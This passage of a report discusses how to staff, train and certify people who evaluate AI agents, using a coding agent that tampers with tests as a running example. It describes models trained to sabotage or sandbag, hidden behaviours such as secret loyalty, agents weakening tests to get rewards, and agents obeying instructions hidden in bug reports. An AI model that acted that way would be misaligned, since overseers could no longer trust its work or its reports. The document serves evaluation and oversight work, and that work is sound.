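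That is a good reason to include a former insider on the team, but not to fill it with former insiders. Knowledge of a developer's systems helps most with probing and interpreting transcripts. It helps much less with calculating an error rate, keeping an evidence file or writing a report that the vendor will dislike, which people from other professions already do. The AI engineer in the team of five helps with four tasks and leads none.

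Shares in the vendor are an easy conflict of interest to spot, and Kalkar and colleagues would exclude evaluators if they or their close relatives hold any. The employer should also ask about job offers, since someone who hopes to join the vendor has a reason to be lenient. Former employees of the vendor can also be biased against it, especially if they left after an argument.

Shared beliefs are harder to detect, and Kalkar and colleagues say more research is needed on how to gauge them. A simple check is to have each member privately write down, before the trial, how often they expect the agent to tamper, which failure worries them most and what result would change their mind. If all five name the same failure, the team should show its list of hazards to someone from a different background, such as a customer-support manager, and ask what is missing.

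A team can depend on AI developers even if none of its members has worked for one, because an evaluator who offends a company may lose access to its models. Buck says that his organisation, Redwood, could survive being shut out because it doesn't rely much on official relationships with developers. Hiring from other professions won't remove the pressure to stay on good terms with developers if an evaluator does rely on those relationships.

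Readers of a report can account for these ties only if they know about them. Of the 20 reports that *Audit Cards* examined, 12 gave some information about the evaluators' expertise, but only three gave any about their background. The company could require its team to list its members' former employers in the report, in aggregate if any of them want privacy.

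## Training people who arrive from other professions

A company's new evaluation team might include a safety engineer, a penetration tester, a psychometrician and a financial auditor who have never worked with AI agents. The employer has to teach them how agents behave and how to notice when an old habit no longer works. Nobody appears to have tested a course that teaches this, so the best guide is research on training for other kinds of judgement.

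### An hour of lessons in forecasting

Between 2011 and 2015, the US intelligence community sponsored tournaments in which university teams forecast world events. One team, the Good Judgment Project, used them to test whether training improves forecasts. *Developing expert political judgment* (Chang, Chen and colleagues, 2016) describes how the project randomly assigned volunteers to less than an hour of training or none. The lessons covered how to start from the frequency of similar past events, when to average several estimates, and how to avoid common biases. For about nine months, both groups estimated the probability of events such as Russia testing an intercontinental missile by a certain date, and they could revise their answers.

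The researchers measured accuracy with Brier scores, which square the gap between the forecast and what happened. A perfect forecast scored 0 and the worst possible scored 2. Someone who gave an event an 80% chance scored 0.08 if it happened and 1.28 if it didn't. The trained group's scores were 10% to 12% better than the untrained group's in the first two tournaments and 6% to 7% better in the last two.

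Scoring forecasts promptly let forecasters correct their mistakes while they still had questions to answer. It also let the researchers detect a fairly small benefit from training. Forecasters who updated their answers more often tended to be more accurate, but those who returned for another year were not significantly better than newcomers. Both groups could see their scores, so the experiment doesn't show how much the scoring helped.

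The volunteers were mostly well-educated, spent about four hours a week on forecasts, and predicted world politics rather than AI. Still, the training takes only an hour, so an evaluation team should try it. Before a trial, each member could look up how often similar agents tampered in earlier trials and start their prediction from that rate.

### Changing a routine when its assumptions fail

In 1986 the psychologists Giyoo Hatano and Kayoko Inagaki distinguished routine expertise from adaptive expertise. Routine experts are fast and accurate at familiar work. Adaptive experts also understand why their methods work, so they can change a routine when its assumptions fail. A penetration tester with only routine expertise might check a fix to an AI agent by repeating the attack once. A tester with adaptive expertise would know that one repeat is usually enough for ordinary software because it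 usually responds the same way each time. Since an AI agent may not, they would repeat the attack many times.

Some of the best evidence that people can learn to adapt comes from error management training, in which trainees get little step-by-step guidance and instructors encourage them to make mistakes and learn from them. In 2008 Nina Keith and Michael Frese combined 24 studies that compared this with other kinds of training. Trainees who had error management training did better by 0.20 standard deviations on tasks like those they had practised, and by 0.80 on tasks that required a new approach. Many of the studies taught people to use computer software, so the evidence is stronger for beginners learning to cope with a changed task than for experienced auditors becoming more adaptable by taking a course.

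The employer can design an exercise in which the way the agent cheats changes partway through. Trainees might spend a morning finding runs in which a coding agent edited a test file. In the afternoon, the supervisor gives them runs in which the agent leaves the tests alone but writes code that recognises the test inputs. Trainees who still look only for edited files have learned the routine without understanding its purpose.

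### Creating feedback when real outcomes are rare

Evaluators seldom get the prompt, clear feedback that people need to develop reliable judgement. A trainer can supply some of that feedback by planting flaws for them to find. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three versions of a Claude model to sabotage Anthropic's work, but not to hide the sabotage, and mixed them with two benign versions. An automated auditor generated about 2,100 transcripts, and a human auditor then had two hours to work out which models were saboteurs.

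The human auditor classified all five models correctly, putting the probability of being a saboteur above 97% for each of the three saboteurs and below 50% for each of the two benign models. The automated auditor's summaries and average scores exposed only one saboteur, because the evidence against the other two got lost among thousands of transcripts. The human found that evidence by reading the transcripts with the highest scores for worrying behaviour. An exercise like this would teach a newcomer not to rely on averages. But this one involved only one human auditor, who already did this work at Anthropic, so it doesn't show how quickly a newcomer would learn.

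People can't repeat an exercise once they know the answer, as Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025) points out. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) provides a supply of cases, with 56 released models that each have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or secret loyalty to a country, and are trained not to confess. Each behaviour comes in four versions. A trainee who has found a behaviour once will probably recognise it in the other three, so the collection is closer to 14 fresh cases than 56.

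Sheshadri and colleagues tested AI investigators rather than people. Using ordinary conversation, the investigators identified a model's hidden behaviour in only 35.5% of attempts, even with ten guesses each time. Trainers could try starting with models that learned a behaviour from documents describing it, since those behaviours were easier to identify than ones learned from examples. They should also include some unmodified models, so that trainees don't come to expect that there is always something to find.

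Some planted flaws are too hard to find for a pass-or-fail exercise. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), a team of researchers could not reliably identify models trained to underperform on tests. Trainees could still use such a case to learn when to say that the evidence is insufficient. Anthropic warns that planted behaviours may not resemble the problems that arise in real models, which is a reason to include transcripts from real incidents.

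A second team can provide feedback even when no one knows the right answer. The European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025) describes an exercise by a network of government AI institutes, three of which ran the cybersecurity evaluations of AI agents. According to UK AISI, the network's members agree that evaluations should, in principle, be repeatable. Brundage and colleagues suggest having a second auditor redo an audit with the same access and measuring how often auditors reach similar conclusions from the same evidence.

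Two trainees could repeat part of the coding agent trial using only the first team's written instructions. If they find tampering in 8% of runs and the first team found it in 2%, they should look for a setting or scoring decision that nobody wrote down. Matching results would be reassuring but not conclusive, since both teams could miss the same kind of cheating.

Writing down predictions before seeing the results stops people from deciding afterwards that they had expected those results. Liu and Yang (2026), in *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, had GPT-6 Astra audit 32 models that predict how stroke patients will fare. They had planted one flaw in each of 24 models and left eight clean. They expected GPT-6 Astra to find the flaw in at least 70% of audits, and at most 10% of the problems it reported to fail a check against the model.

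GPT-6 Astra found the planted flaw in 69 of 72 audits, or 96%. But 60% of the 1,089 reported problems that the researchers could check failed, mostly because the effect was real but too small to count. The 96% would have looked like an almost complete success without Liu and Yang's prediction about false alarms. Trainees should likewise predict both how many planted flaws they will find and how many of their reports will be wrong.

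### Four conversion plans

The following plans are a proposal. They are based on the evidence about transfer and training, but nobody has tested them.

All four newcomers need the same introduction to AI models. Developers first train a model to predict text, then reward it for results, such as code that passes its tests. An agent that earned rewards by weakening tests may keep weakening them once in use. The agent receives its instructions as text, along with the bug reports and files it reads, so it can end up following an instruction hidden in a bug report. To see how much behaviour varies, each newcomer should run the agent 20 times on one simple bug, change a sentence in the prompt, run it another 20 times, and read all 40 transcripts.

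| Entrant | Habit that helps at once | Habit that misleads | What to learn about models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety engineer | Tracing how a failure could reach customers, including through human error | Treating a part's failure rate as stable | How rewards in training can encourage shortcuts, and how behaviour changes between versions |
| Penetration tester | Agreeing on the rules first, then asking what an intruder could reach | Accepting one failed attack as proof of a fix | Why rewording a prompt can revive an attack, and how to get a model's best performance |
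| Psychometrician | Asking whether a score measures what its name suggests | Assuming that a model finds the same things hard as people do | How test questions leak into training data, and how prompts, tools and reasoning settings change scores |
| Financial auditor | Checking claims against original records and documenting the work | Treating a completed approval as evidence that the reviewer caught any problems | Why a model's account of its own work may be false, and which version and settings the records cover |

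Each entrant then does a supervised task in which the supervisor knows what is wrong.

The safety engineer analyses a copy of the repository with two planted routes to harm. One involves a broken safeguard, while in the other every part works but the review screen hides the change that matters. The engineer is ready after finding both and specifying a test for each that an AI engineer can run. The supervisor then announces a new version of the agent, and the engineer has to say which results are no longer valid.

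For the penetration tester, the supervisor prepares an agent that the vendor has supposedly fixed but still obeys a hidden instruction in one run out of ten. A single retest would miss this 90% of the time, while 30 independent runs would reveal it about 96% of the time. The tester should also try other wordings and report how often each attack worked, instead of declaring the agent "fixed" or "vulnerable".

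The psychometrician gets 40 transcripts and a scoring rule that misses several kinds of tampering, improves the rule, and applies it to 40 new transcripts that the supervisor has already classified. A second person using the improved rule should reach nearly the same verdicts. The psychometrician should also run a small pilot, because someone who has only read finished transcripts may not realise how much the set-up affects the transcripts.

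The auditor receives a complete set of approvals for 60 of the agent's changes, three of which contain weakened tests. The auditor is ready if they ask an engineer to examine the changes, not just the approvals, and refuse to give a clean conclusion until the engineer has done so.

A trainee who finds both planted flaws in one case may have been lucky, since someone with an even chance of spotting each would find both a quarter of the time. Supervisors should therefore use several cases before letting anyone work alone, and should discuss the answers the same day, while trainees still remember why they made each decision.

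### Courses and fellowships that already exist

A few existing programmes teach parts of this. The International Programme on AI Evaluation covers psychometrics and statistics as well as AI, according to a participant's account, *Exploring the Science of AI Evaluation* (Mason-Williams, 2026). Measurement and evaluations play a "significant part" in a Harvard course on AI safety, according to *AI Safety Course Intro Blog* (2025). ARENA, a bootcamp in London, devotes one week to evaluations. MATS, a research fellowship, pairs people with mentors in AI safety. *AI Test, Evaluation, and Red Teaming* (Werner, 2026), on the website of the auditing company BABL AI, describes the company's bootcamp for people who already work in auditing or governance.

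| Programme | Length | Intake | Published results |
|---|---|---|---|
| International Programme on AI Evaluation, 2026 | Five months | 40, from more than 600 applicants | No outcome data |
| Harvard course, autumn 2025 | One semester | 65 students | Average rating of 4.43 out of 5; department average 3.99 |
| ARENA, May–June 2026 | Five weeks, the first optional | 27, from 571 applicants; 26 finished | Self-rated confidence in evaluations rose from 3.7 to 7.3 out of 10 |
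| MATS, summer 2026 | 12 weeks (10 in autumn) | About 120 offers, from about 2,200 applicants | Says about 80% of past fellows work in AI safety or security |
| BABL AI bootcamp, 2026 | Five weeks | About 30 | No outcome data |

None of these results shows whether people became better evaluators. The figures from Harvard (2025) measure satisfaction, and only 35 of the 65 students gave the course an overall rating. ARENA relies on participants' judgements of their own skill. They thought they could have learned the evaluations material on their own in 1.3 weeks, the shortest time for any part of the course. Some wanted quicker feedback on their exercises and more guidance on baselines and statistical significance, which a psychometrician could provide. Six had full-time AI safety jobs arranged by the end, but all six had received their offers before the course began.

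The 80% figure from MATS is weak evidence of what the fellowship taught, because MATS accepts only about one applicant in 18 and many of those accepted might have found such work anyway. MATS also surveyed 123 former fellows and acknowledges that successful ones were more likely to reply. In its summary, MATS says connections and credentials mattered more than skills, but the most common single answer was improved research or technical skill (32 people), followed by a stronger CV (30) and professional connections (24).

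A penetration tester who programs in Python might do well at ARENA, though only one of the 26 people who finished it was working in cybersecurity when they started. MATS is open to technical researchers without machine-learning experience and would suit a psychometrician who wants to do research. BABL AI's course looks closest to what a financial auditor needs. The company says many governance professionals have little practice in designing tests and interpreting results, which is plausible, though the company benefits if people believe it.

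Government institutes contribute tools and joint exercises, though the exercises are mainly for their own staff. ARENA teaches its participants to use Inspect, the evaluation software from Britain's AISI. No government course for career changers seems to have published results.

Brundage and colleagues propose giving academic researchers extra training so they can work on audits alongside their research. Many graduate students and professors already have the technical skills, and some would welcome the income. Auditors recruited from universities could also have fewer ties to AI companies, though an audit organisation would still have to ask doctoral students where they hope to work next.

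Popular courses could test fairly cheaply whether they work. ARENA, for example, could choose by lottery among applicants it considers equally qualified, then give those who got in and those who didn't the same planted-flaw exercise after the course. With 26 people in each group, it would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.8 standard deviations. Pooling three courses of that size would lower the difference it could detect, with the same 80% chance, to about 0.45 standard deviations.

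## Certifying evaluators and accrediting their organisations

A supervisor can tell which trainees are ready to evaluate an agent by watching them work on exercises with planted flaws. A company that hires outsiders to test its coding agent hasn't watched them work, so it will probably look for a credential. A credential can apply to a person, a method or a firm, and buyers easily confuse the three.

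### What each credential checks

Three firms bidding to evaluate the coding agent could all miss a weakened test, even if one has a certified lead tester, another has a quality mark for its testing method, and a national body has accredited the third.

| Credential | What someone has checked | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Certifying people | Knowledge or skill, usually in an exam | People pass the exam but can't do the work |
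| Registering people | Qualifications, experience and agreement to a code of conduct | Nobody investigates complaints or removes bad members |
| Certifying a process | Whether a method, such as a bias audit, follows a standard | The standard is out of date, or the method doesn't suit the system |
| Accrediting firms | Whether an organisation is competent, impartial and consistent | A good firm sends a weak team |
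| Licensing | Whether someone meets a legal minimum, without which they may not do the work | Capable people stay away, and prices rise |

Registration is useful mainly if members are overseen after they join, because otherwise the register does little more than list their names. Partnership on AI's *Building Justified Trust in AI Assurers* recommends that an overseeing body regularly reassess members' competence, keep a public list of them, investigate complaints and publish the outcome of disciplinary cases.

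Accreditation bodies such as the United Kingdom Accreditation Service (UKAS) usually accredit organisations that certify others. In November 2025 the British Standards Institution (BSI) became the first body UKAS accredited to certify companies against ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for managing AI within an organisation, according to BSI (2025). If the coding agent's vendor has such a certificate, a competent outsider has checked how the vendor manages AI, but the certificate doesn't show how often the agent tampers with tests.

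Official approval of a firm can also hide poor work. Kalkar and colleagues give the example of credit rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis. The US government had designated the agencies, but banks paid for their own ratings and could go to another agency if they didn't get the top grade. Investors relied on those grades and lost heavily when the housing market collapsed.

### Why Britain began with people

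In its September 2025 roadmap, the UK government compared certifying or registering people, certifying processes, and accrediting firms. It decided that building a profession would improve quality the most in the near term.

The roadmap objected to certifying processes for several reasons. Assurance firms combine methods differently for each client, so a certificate for one method is little evidence of the quality of the whole job. A certificate also covers a method only as it was when certified, and could make experts appear to agree when they don't. The roadmap cites a World Privacy Forum report which suggests that up to 38% of AI governance tools may use measures that could cause harm, and a quality mark would make such measures look respectable.

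The government thought accreditation was promising, but that there were too few standards to assess firms against. Its preferred option had a similar problem, because a profession needs an agreed list of skills and courses that teach them, and AI assurance had neither. The roadmap acknowledges this and postpones certification until a consortium has done the preparatory work. It suggests starting with AI auditing, which is more mature than other kinds of assurance.

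The consortium began work in June 2026, nine months after the roadmap, for an initial term of one year. BCS, the chartered institute for IT, leads it. BCS's *AI assurance leading a new profession responsibly* lists what it should produce in that year:

- a framework of skills and competencies
- a voluntary code of ethics and a process for registering people
- a statement of the information that different kinds of assurance require
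- recommendations on data standards and on working with other countries' schemes
- recommendations on how AI assurance could become a recognised profession

The consortium has not yet decided whether people should be certified or registered. techUK's *One year on* (2026), which announced a meeting on 28 September, described the code, the skills framework and the information work as "underway". Britain still had no agreed competency framework and no professional body for the field. A company hiring evaluators at the end of 2026 therefore can't use the consortium's work to choose between candidates.

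Some of the organisations designing the system could profit from it. BCS already registers IT professionals, the British Standards Institution sells certification, and UKAS accredits certifiers. But they also know how such schemes work, and the consortium includes the Ada Lovelace Institute, which is a research organisation, and two independent experts.

BCS's surveys suggest that people want formal recognition. In a YouGov poll of more than 2,000 adults, described in BCS's *AI ethics and professional registrations in the UK report*, 85% thought that IT professionals whose systems affect the public should have to join a register and follow a code, like doctors or lawyers. *AI industry needs to 'professionalise'* (O'Sullivan, 2026) reports that four in five BCS members want recognised ethics training or certification in AI. These figures show demand, but they don't show that a register would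 improve anyone's work. The public may also expect too much of certificates, since 53% of respondents in another British survey wrongly believed that AI tools must be certified before they go on sale.

Accreditation has moved faster than the roadmap implied, but mostly for work on management systems. In September 2025, seven certification bodies were close to completing UKAS's pilot and twelve more were applying. Another problem raised in the roadmap was that no UKAS-accredited organisation issued certificates in AI assurance. That changed on 18 August 2026, when UKAS accredited the training and certification company PECB to certify people who implement or audit AI management systems, according to PECB (2026). Someone with a PECB auditor's certificate should know how to check that the vendor reviews its agent's failures, but finding those failures in a transcript takes a different skill.

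### What practitioners expect from certificates

The 15 people Groves and colleagues interviewed for *Going pro?* agreed that the work takes technical, legal and risk-management skills, but few thought one person could be expert in all three. They preferred a team of specialists, which would also need people who could explain a legal rule to an engineer or a test result to a lawyer.

They no longer agreed when they discussed particular systems. Auditors of conventional predictive systems, such as software that ranks job applicants, have fairly settled ways to look for bias. Evaluators of generative models also need to know how to design prompts and test many variations. One practitioner thought the methods for testing agents were "80% non-overlapping" with those for existing generative models. If that is even roughly right, the company could learn little from a general certificate in AI auditing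 about whether its holder could test a coding agent.

Nearly all the interviewees thought certification or accreditation would be useful, but they had several worries about relying on it:

- Clients can't tell a demanding certificate from one that, in an interviewee's words, "just look[s] nice".
- Experienced people may not bother to get certified, so a certificate could become a sign of inexperience.
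- A certificate may go out of date when the technology or the law changes.
- Someone with a general certificate may wrongly believe that it qualifies them to judge a system in a specialised field such as finance.

They also disagreed about who should issue certificates, and many suggested their own organisation. Two wanted regulators to be able to act against certified people who broke professional rules.

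Fifteen interviews can't show how common these views are, and some interviewees had a stake in certification. But the worry that experienced people will stay away is easy to check. A new scheme could invite respected evaluators to sit its exam anonymously before it opens. If they do no better than newcomers, the exam is measuring the wrong things. Publishing the result if they do well would give employers a reason to value the certificate.

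### What rules require of evaluators

Governments have begun to say who may evaluate AI systems, mostly in broad terms. According to Kalkar and colleagues, Illinois's SB 315 requires "qualified professionals" to carry out its annual audits. That term could cover an accountant, a virologist or a penetration tester, so much will depend on how the state applies it. California's SB 813 requires organisations applying for official designation to demonstrate "expertise, independence, and documented methods" for evaluating AI. A well-documented method can still be poor, so the state will need people who can tell whether the method works.

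The European Union's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, from July 2025, calls for evaluation teams that combine technical knowledge of AI with knowledge of the risk they are assessing. Examples of suitable qualifications include a doctorate or recognised publications, the design of a widely used evaluation method, and three years' applied experience in a relevant field. If the field is new, experience in another field can count instead, provided the knowledge transfers directly.

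That last provision helps people from other professions, but someone still has to judge which of their skills transfer. Three years' experience is also a weak guide to how well a person will work, as hiring research in other jobs shows. The code generally expects outside evaluators as well as internal ones, but a company that searches early and can't find qualified outsiders may go ahead without them. A company could therefore avoid outside scrutiny by setting an unreasonably high standard for "qualified". A public list of evaluators with tested skills would make that harder.

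The most detailed requirements are in ISO/IEC 42006, the 2025 standard for bodies that certify companies' AI management systems. NABCB's *Artificial Intelligence Management System (AIMS) Documentation Review Report* (2026), a checklist from India's accreditation board, reproduces them clause by clause. Every auditor must have "the skills to apply their knowledge" of AI, management systems and auditing. Technical knowledge of the activity being audited can be spread across the team, so an auditor who has never worked with coding agents could join a team with someone who has. The team as a whole must be able to trace signs of a serious incident back to the part of the management system that failed.

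The standard also requires the people who review the audit report and decide whether to grant the certificate to have the relevant knowledge, even though they never visit the client. This is a useful precaution, because a manager who doesn't understand an expert team's doubts can leave them out of the conclusion.

Certification bodies may not advise their certification clients on managing AI, information security, data protection or risk. The standard also bars them from doing a client's internal audits, even if they call the work an "inspection" or "assessment". An employee who has advised a client should normally wait two years before helping to audit it.

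Under ISO/IEC 42006, each certification body decides how deep its auditors' knowledge must be, so two accredited bodies could set different standards. The audits also focus on how a company manages AI. One of Groves and colleagues' interviewees complained that a company can meet some requirements of ISO/IEC 42001 by doing very little or an enormous amount. The team evaluating the coding agent could copy ISO/IEC 42006's rules on independence and shared expertise without adopting its approach to testing.

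### Whether credentials improve the work

Nobody has measured whether certified AI evaluators do better work than others. The best available evidence comes from licensing in other occupations. A 2015 White House review found that most studies did not show that licensing improved quality, though quality is hard to measure. In the studies it reviewed, licensing tended to raise prices, by 3% to 16%.

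Accounting is the case closest to AI evaluation. American states began to require 150 credit hours of higher education for a certified public accountant's licence, about a year more than a bachelor's degree. They did so at different times, which allowed the economist John Barrios to compare accountants who qualified under the old and new rules.

A 2022 study by Barrios found that the rule requiring a fifth year of study reduced the number of both strong and weak candidates entering the profession. Accountants who qualified under the rule did no better in their careers than those who qualified without it, left public accounting at similar rates and wrote about as well. Careers and writing are indirect measures of quality, so the rule may have prevented some audit errors that Barrios couldn't observe. But employers would probably have noticed if the extra year had made people much better accountants.

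Licensing has sometimes worked. Many American states began to license midwives in the early twentieth century, and D. Mark Anderson and colleagues estimated in 2020 that this reduced deaths among mothers by 6% to 7%. One likely reason licensing achieved more for midwives than the new rule did for accountants is that many midwives had little formal training, and better hygiene could save lives. Accountants already had to earn a degree and pass a difficult exam, and the new rule added study time without testing another skill.

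AI evaluation has something in common with both. Requiring evaluators to know how to calculate an error rate would exclude some people whose reports are misleading, and those people could learn the skill in weeks. Requiring a master's degree in AI would be more like requiring the fifth year of accounting study. It would exclude many experienced safety engineers and forensic examiners without showing that the remaining evaluators could find a weakened test.

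Exams can predict later performance if they test something close to the job. In a study published in 2007, Robyn Tamblyn and colleagues followed more than 3,000 Canadian doctors who had taken a clinical skills exam that included consultations with actors playing patients. Doctors with low scores for communication later received more complaints. The study doesn't show that the exam made anyone a better doctor.

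### How many cases an exam needs

Medical examiners found that a doctor who handles one case well may handle the next one badly. Since the 1970s, studies have typically found a correlation of only 0.1 to 0.3 between doctors' performance on one case and another. Researchers call this case specificity. Performance depends on knowledge of the particular problem as well as on general skill, which is much the same reason psychologists had trouble with taste experiments.

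An exam therefore needs many cases. Its reliability is the correlation between people's scores on two equivalent versions of the exam. If a single case has a reliability of *r*, an exam with *k* similar cases has a reliability of *kr* ÷ (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*). With *r* = 0.2 and 16 cases, the exam's reliability is 3.2 ÷ 4, or 0.8, a common target for exams with serious consequences.

The table applies this to an exam for AI evaluators in which each case is a flawed report that takes 90 minutes to assess. The last column assumes that half the candidates pass and that scores follow a bell curve.

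| Cases | Time | Reliability | Candidates who would get the same result on a second version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 hours | 0.2 | 56% |
| 4 | 6 hours | 0.5 | 67% |
| 16 | 24 hours | 0.8 | 80% |
| 36 | 54 hours | 0.9 | 86% |

An exam with one case is barely more consistent than a coin toss, which would give 50% of candidates the same result twice. Even with 16 cases, one candidate in five would get a different result on another version of the exam. A single planted report, along with an interview, can still help an employer choose among applicants, but it is a poor basis for a certificate that strangers will rely on for years.

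The 0.2 figure is an assumption borrowed from medicine, because nobody has measured case specificity in AI evaluation. An examiner could estimate it by giving 50 people the same eight cases and calculating how well scores on one case predict scores on another.

Medical schools keep their exams to a manageable length by using short cases. Candidates move between stations, spending perhaps ten minutes at each. An exam for AI evaluators could use 20-minute cases, such as deciding whether one transcript shows tampering, and fit 16 of them into less than five and a half hours. But short cases can't test everything, since someone who reads single transcripts well may still fail to notice that 12 runs are missing from a report.

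A narrower certificate also helps, because its cases have more in common. If cases that all involve coding agents have a reliability of 0.4 each, six together reach 0.8. The holder would have shown skill only with coding agents, but that is the skill the company wants to know about. A broad exam with six cases drawn from biology, cyberattacks, bias and coding agents would take as long, and the company would learn much less from it.

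### Testing evaluators without warning

Exams show what people can do when they know someone is testing them, but everyday work in laboratories can be much worse. In a study published in 1985, Hugh Hansen and colleagues sent urine samples with known contents to 13 American drug-testing laboratories. The samples went through treatment clinics and looked like ordinary patients' samples. Some laboratories found every sample that contained cocaine, and at least one missed them all. The researchers concluded that laboratories took more care with samples they knew to be tests.

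In most forensic laboratories, examiners still know when they are being tested. In a 2014 survey of publicly funded US crime laboratories, only about 10% used blind tests. One reason is that blind tests take effort to set up, because someone has to prepare a convincing fake case, get it into the normal flow of work and keep the result out of real investigations.

The Houston Forensic Science Center has shown that blind testing of analysts is feasible. Its quality staff prepare fake cases with help from the police and submit them alongside real ones. Between 2015 and 2018 they submitted 973 blind samples. Analysts completed 901 and recognised only 51 of them as tests. The fake cases test the packaging, paperwork and review of evidence as well as the analysts.

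Kalkar and colleagues want AI evaluators to take proficiency tests, with some hidden in routine work where possible. An independent provider would run the tests under ISO/IEC 17043, the standard for organisations that run proficiency tests for laboratories. Evaluators would have to show that they can design an evaluation, apply a method, interpret the results and recognise when the evidence doesn't support a conclusion.

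For the coding agent, a coordinator outside the team could mix transcripts of known tampering into those that readers are reviewing, then remove them before anyone calculates the agent's tampering rate. If readers catch 17 of 20, their detection rate is 85%, with a 95% confidence interval of 62–97%. If they catch 85 of 100 over a year, the interval narrows to 76–91%. The planted transcripts need to show different kinds of tampering, since 100 versions of the same trick would mainly test whether readers know that trick. The coordinator should also plant some harmless transcripts that look suspicious, to identify readers who accuse every agent.

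Testing a whole evaluation blind is harder. An accrediting body would need a real company willing to pose as an ordinary client and submit an agent secretly trained to cheat. The evaluators might spend months on it, and somebody would have to pay them. A few such tests a year would be too few to judge any one firm, but they might show whether accredited firms as a group miss serious problems.

A cheaper check is to re-examine work that a firm has finished. Kalkar and colleagues propose reviewing a random sample of evaluations, along with those that matter most and those that attract credible complaints. Reviewers would accept the work, accept it with corrections or declare it seriously deficient. If a conclusion lacked support, the firm would have to repeat the analysis or run more tests at its own expense. This would catch poor reasoning and missing records, but it could miss problems that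 don't show up in the file.

### The dispute over timing

Some people want formal recognition soon because clients are already buying evaluations. Six American AI companies are due to have outside auditors by the end of December 2026, and nothing stops an unqualified firm from offering audits. The British Standards Institution's chief executive has called for a way to tell credible AI governance from "unchecked claims". Her organisation sells certification, but the worry is reasonable, because a bad audit can be worse than none if it persuades a company to give a dangerous agent access to its code.

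Others fear that early rules will preserve poor methods. Several people interviewed by Groves and colleagues pointed to New York City's law on AI hiring tools, which requires auditors to compare how often a tool selects people from different groups. An auditor can do this correctly without learning whether the tool picks suitable candidates. Some interviewees thought the law was still a useful start because it made audits normal. Others thought that even a short period of inadequate standards could reduce assurance to paperwork and damage its reputation.

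The two sides are partly worried about different things. A regulator can set firm requirements now for statistics, record-keeping and conflicts of interest, because practice in these areas changes slowly, and avoid prescribing how evaluators should get a new model to perform at its best.

Modular certificates make a similar separation. Groves and colleagues recommend different tracks for different kinds of work, and one interviewee suggested separate levels for newcomers and experienced practitioners. ICAEW's *Where will AI assurance skills come from* separates foundational skills, such as planning an evaluation and avoiding conflicts of interest, from deeper knowledge of particular kinds of AI. An auditor moving into AI might already have much of the foundation and need only a module on agents, while a penetration tester might need the foundational modules but not the one on agents.

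Kalkar and colleagues apply the same idea to organisations. They would approve a firm for defined types of work, so that one qualified to evaluate AI tutors couldn't automatically assess cyberattack capabilities. They would also introduce requirements in stages. A regulator could combine their proposals with modular certificates like this:

| Stage | What firms must show | What individuals must show |
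|---|---|---|
| At once | Independence, secure handling of data, good records and relevant experts on the team | Foundation exam on evidence, statistics and conflicts of interest |
| Once examiners have enough planted cases | Results from blind tests and reviews of finished work | Practical exam in each type of system they evaluate |
| Once researchers have validated a method | Use of that method, or a good reason for using another | Skill in applying it |

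During the first stage, a firm should have to say when no reliable method exists for answering a question. The company with the coding agent might then learn that the firm can estimate how often the agent tampers in known ways, but not how often it tampers in ways nobody has discovered. This information is more useful than a certificate implying that the firm can estimate both.

Certification modules should expire at different times. A pass in statistics could last five years, while a pass in a practical exam on coding agents might need renewing every year, with new cases based on recent failures, since someone who learned to spot edited test files in 2026 may not recognise what agents do in 2027. The yearly exam could be short because it wouldn't need to retest foundational material.

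The first stage could easily become permanent, because firms that qualify under it will have a reason to oppose the second, especially if blind tests might expose their mistakes. The regulator could prevent this by making every first-stage approval expire after a fixed period, such as two years, and requiring blind test results for renewal. If nobody has created enough planted cases by then, the regulator would have to extend the approvals publicly and explain the delay.
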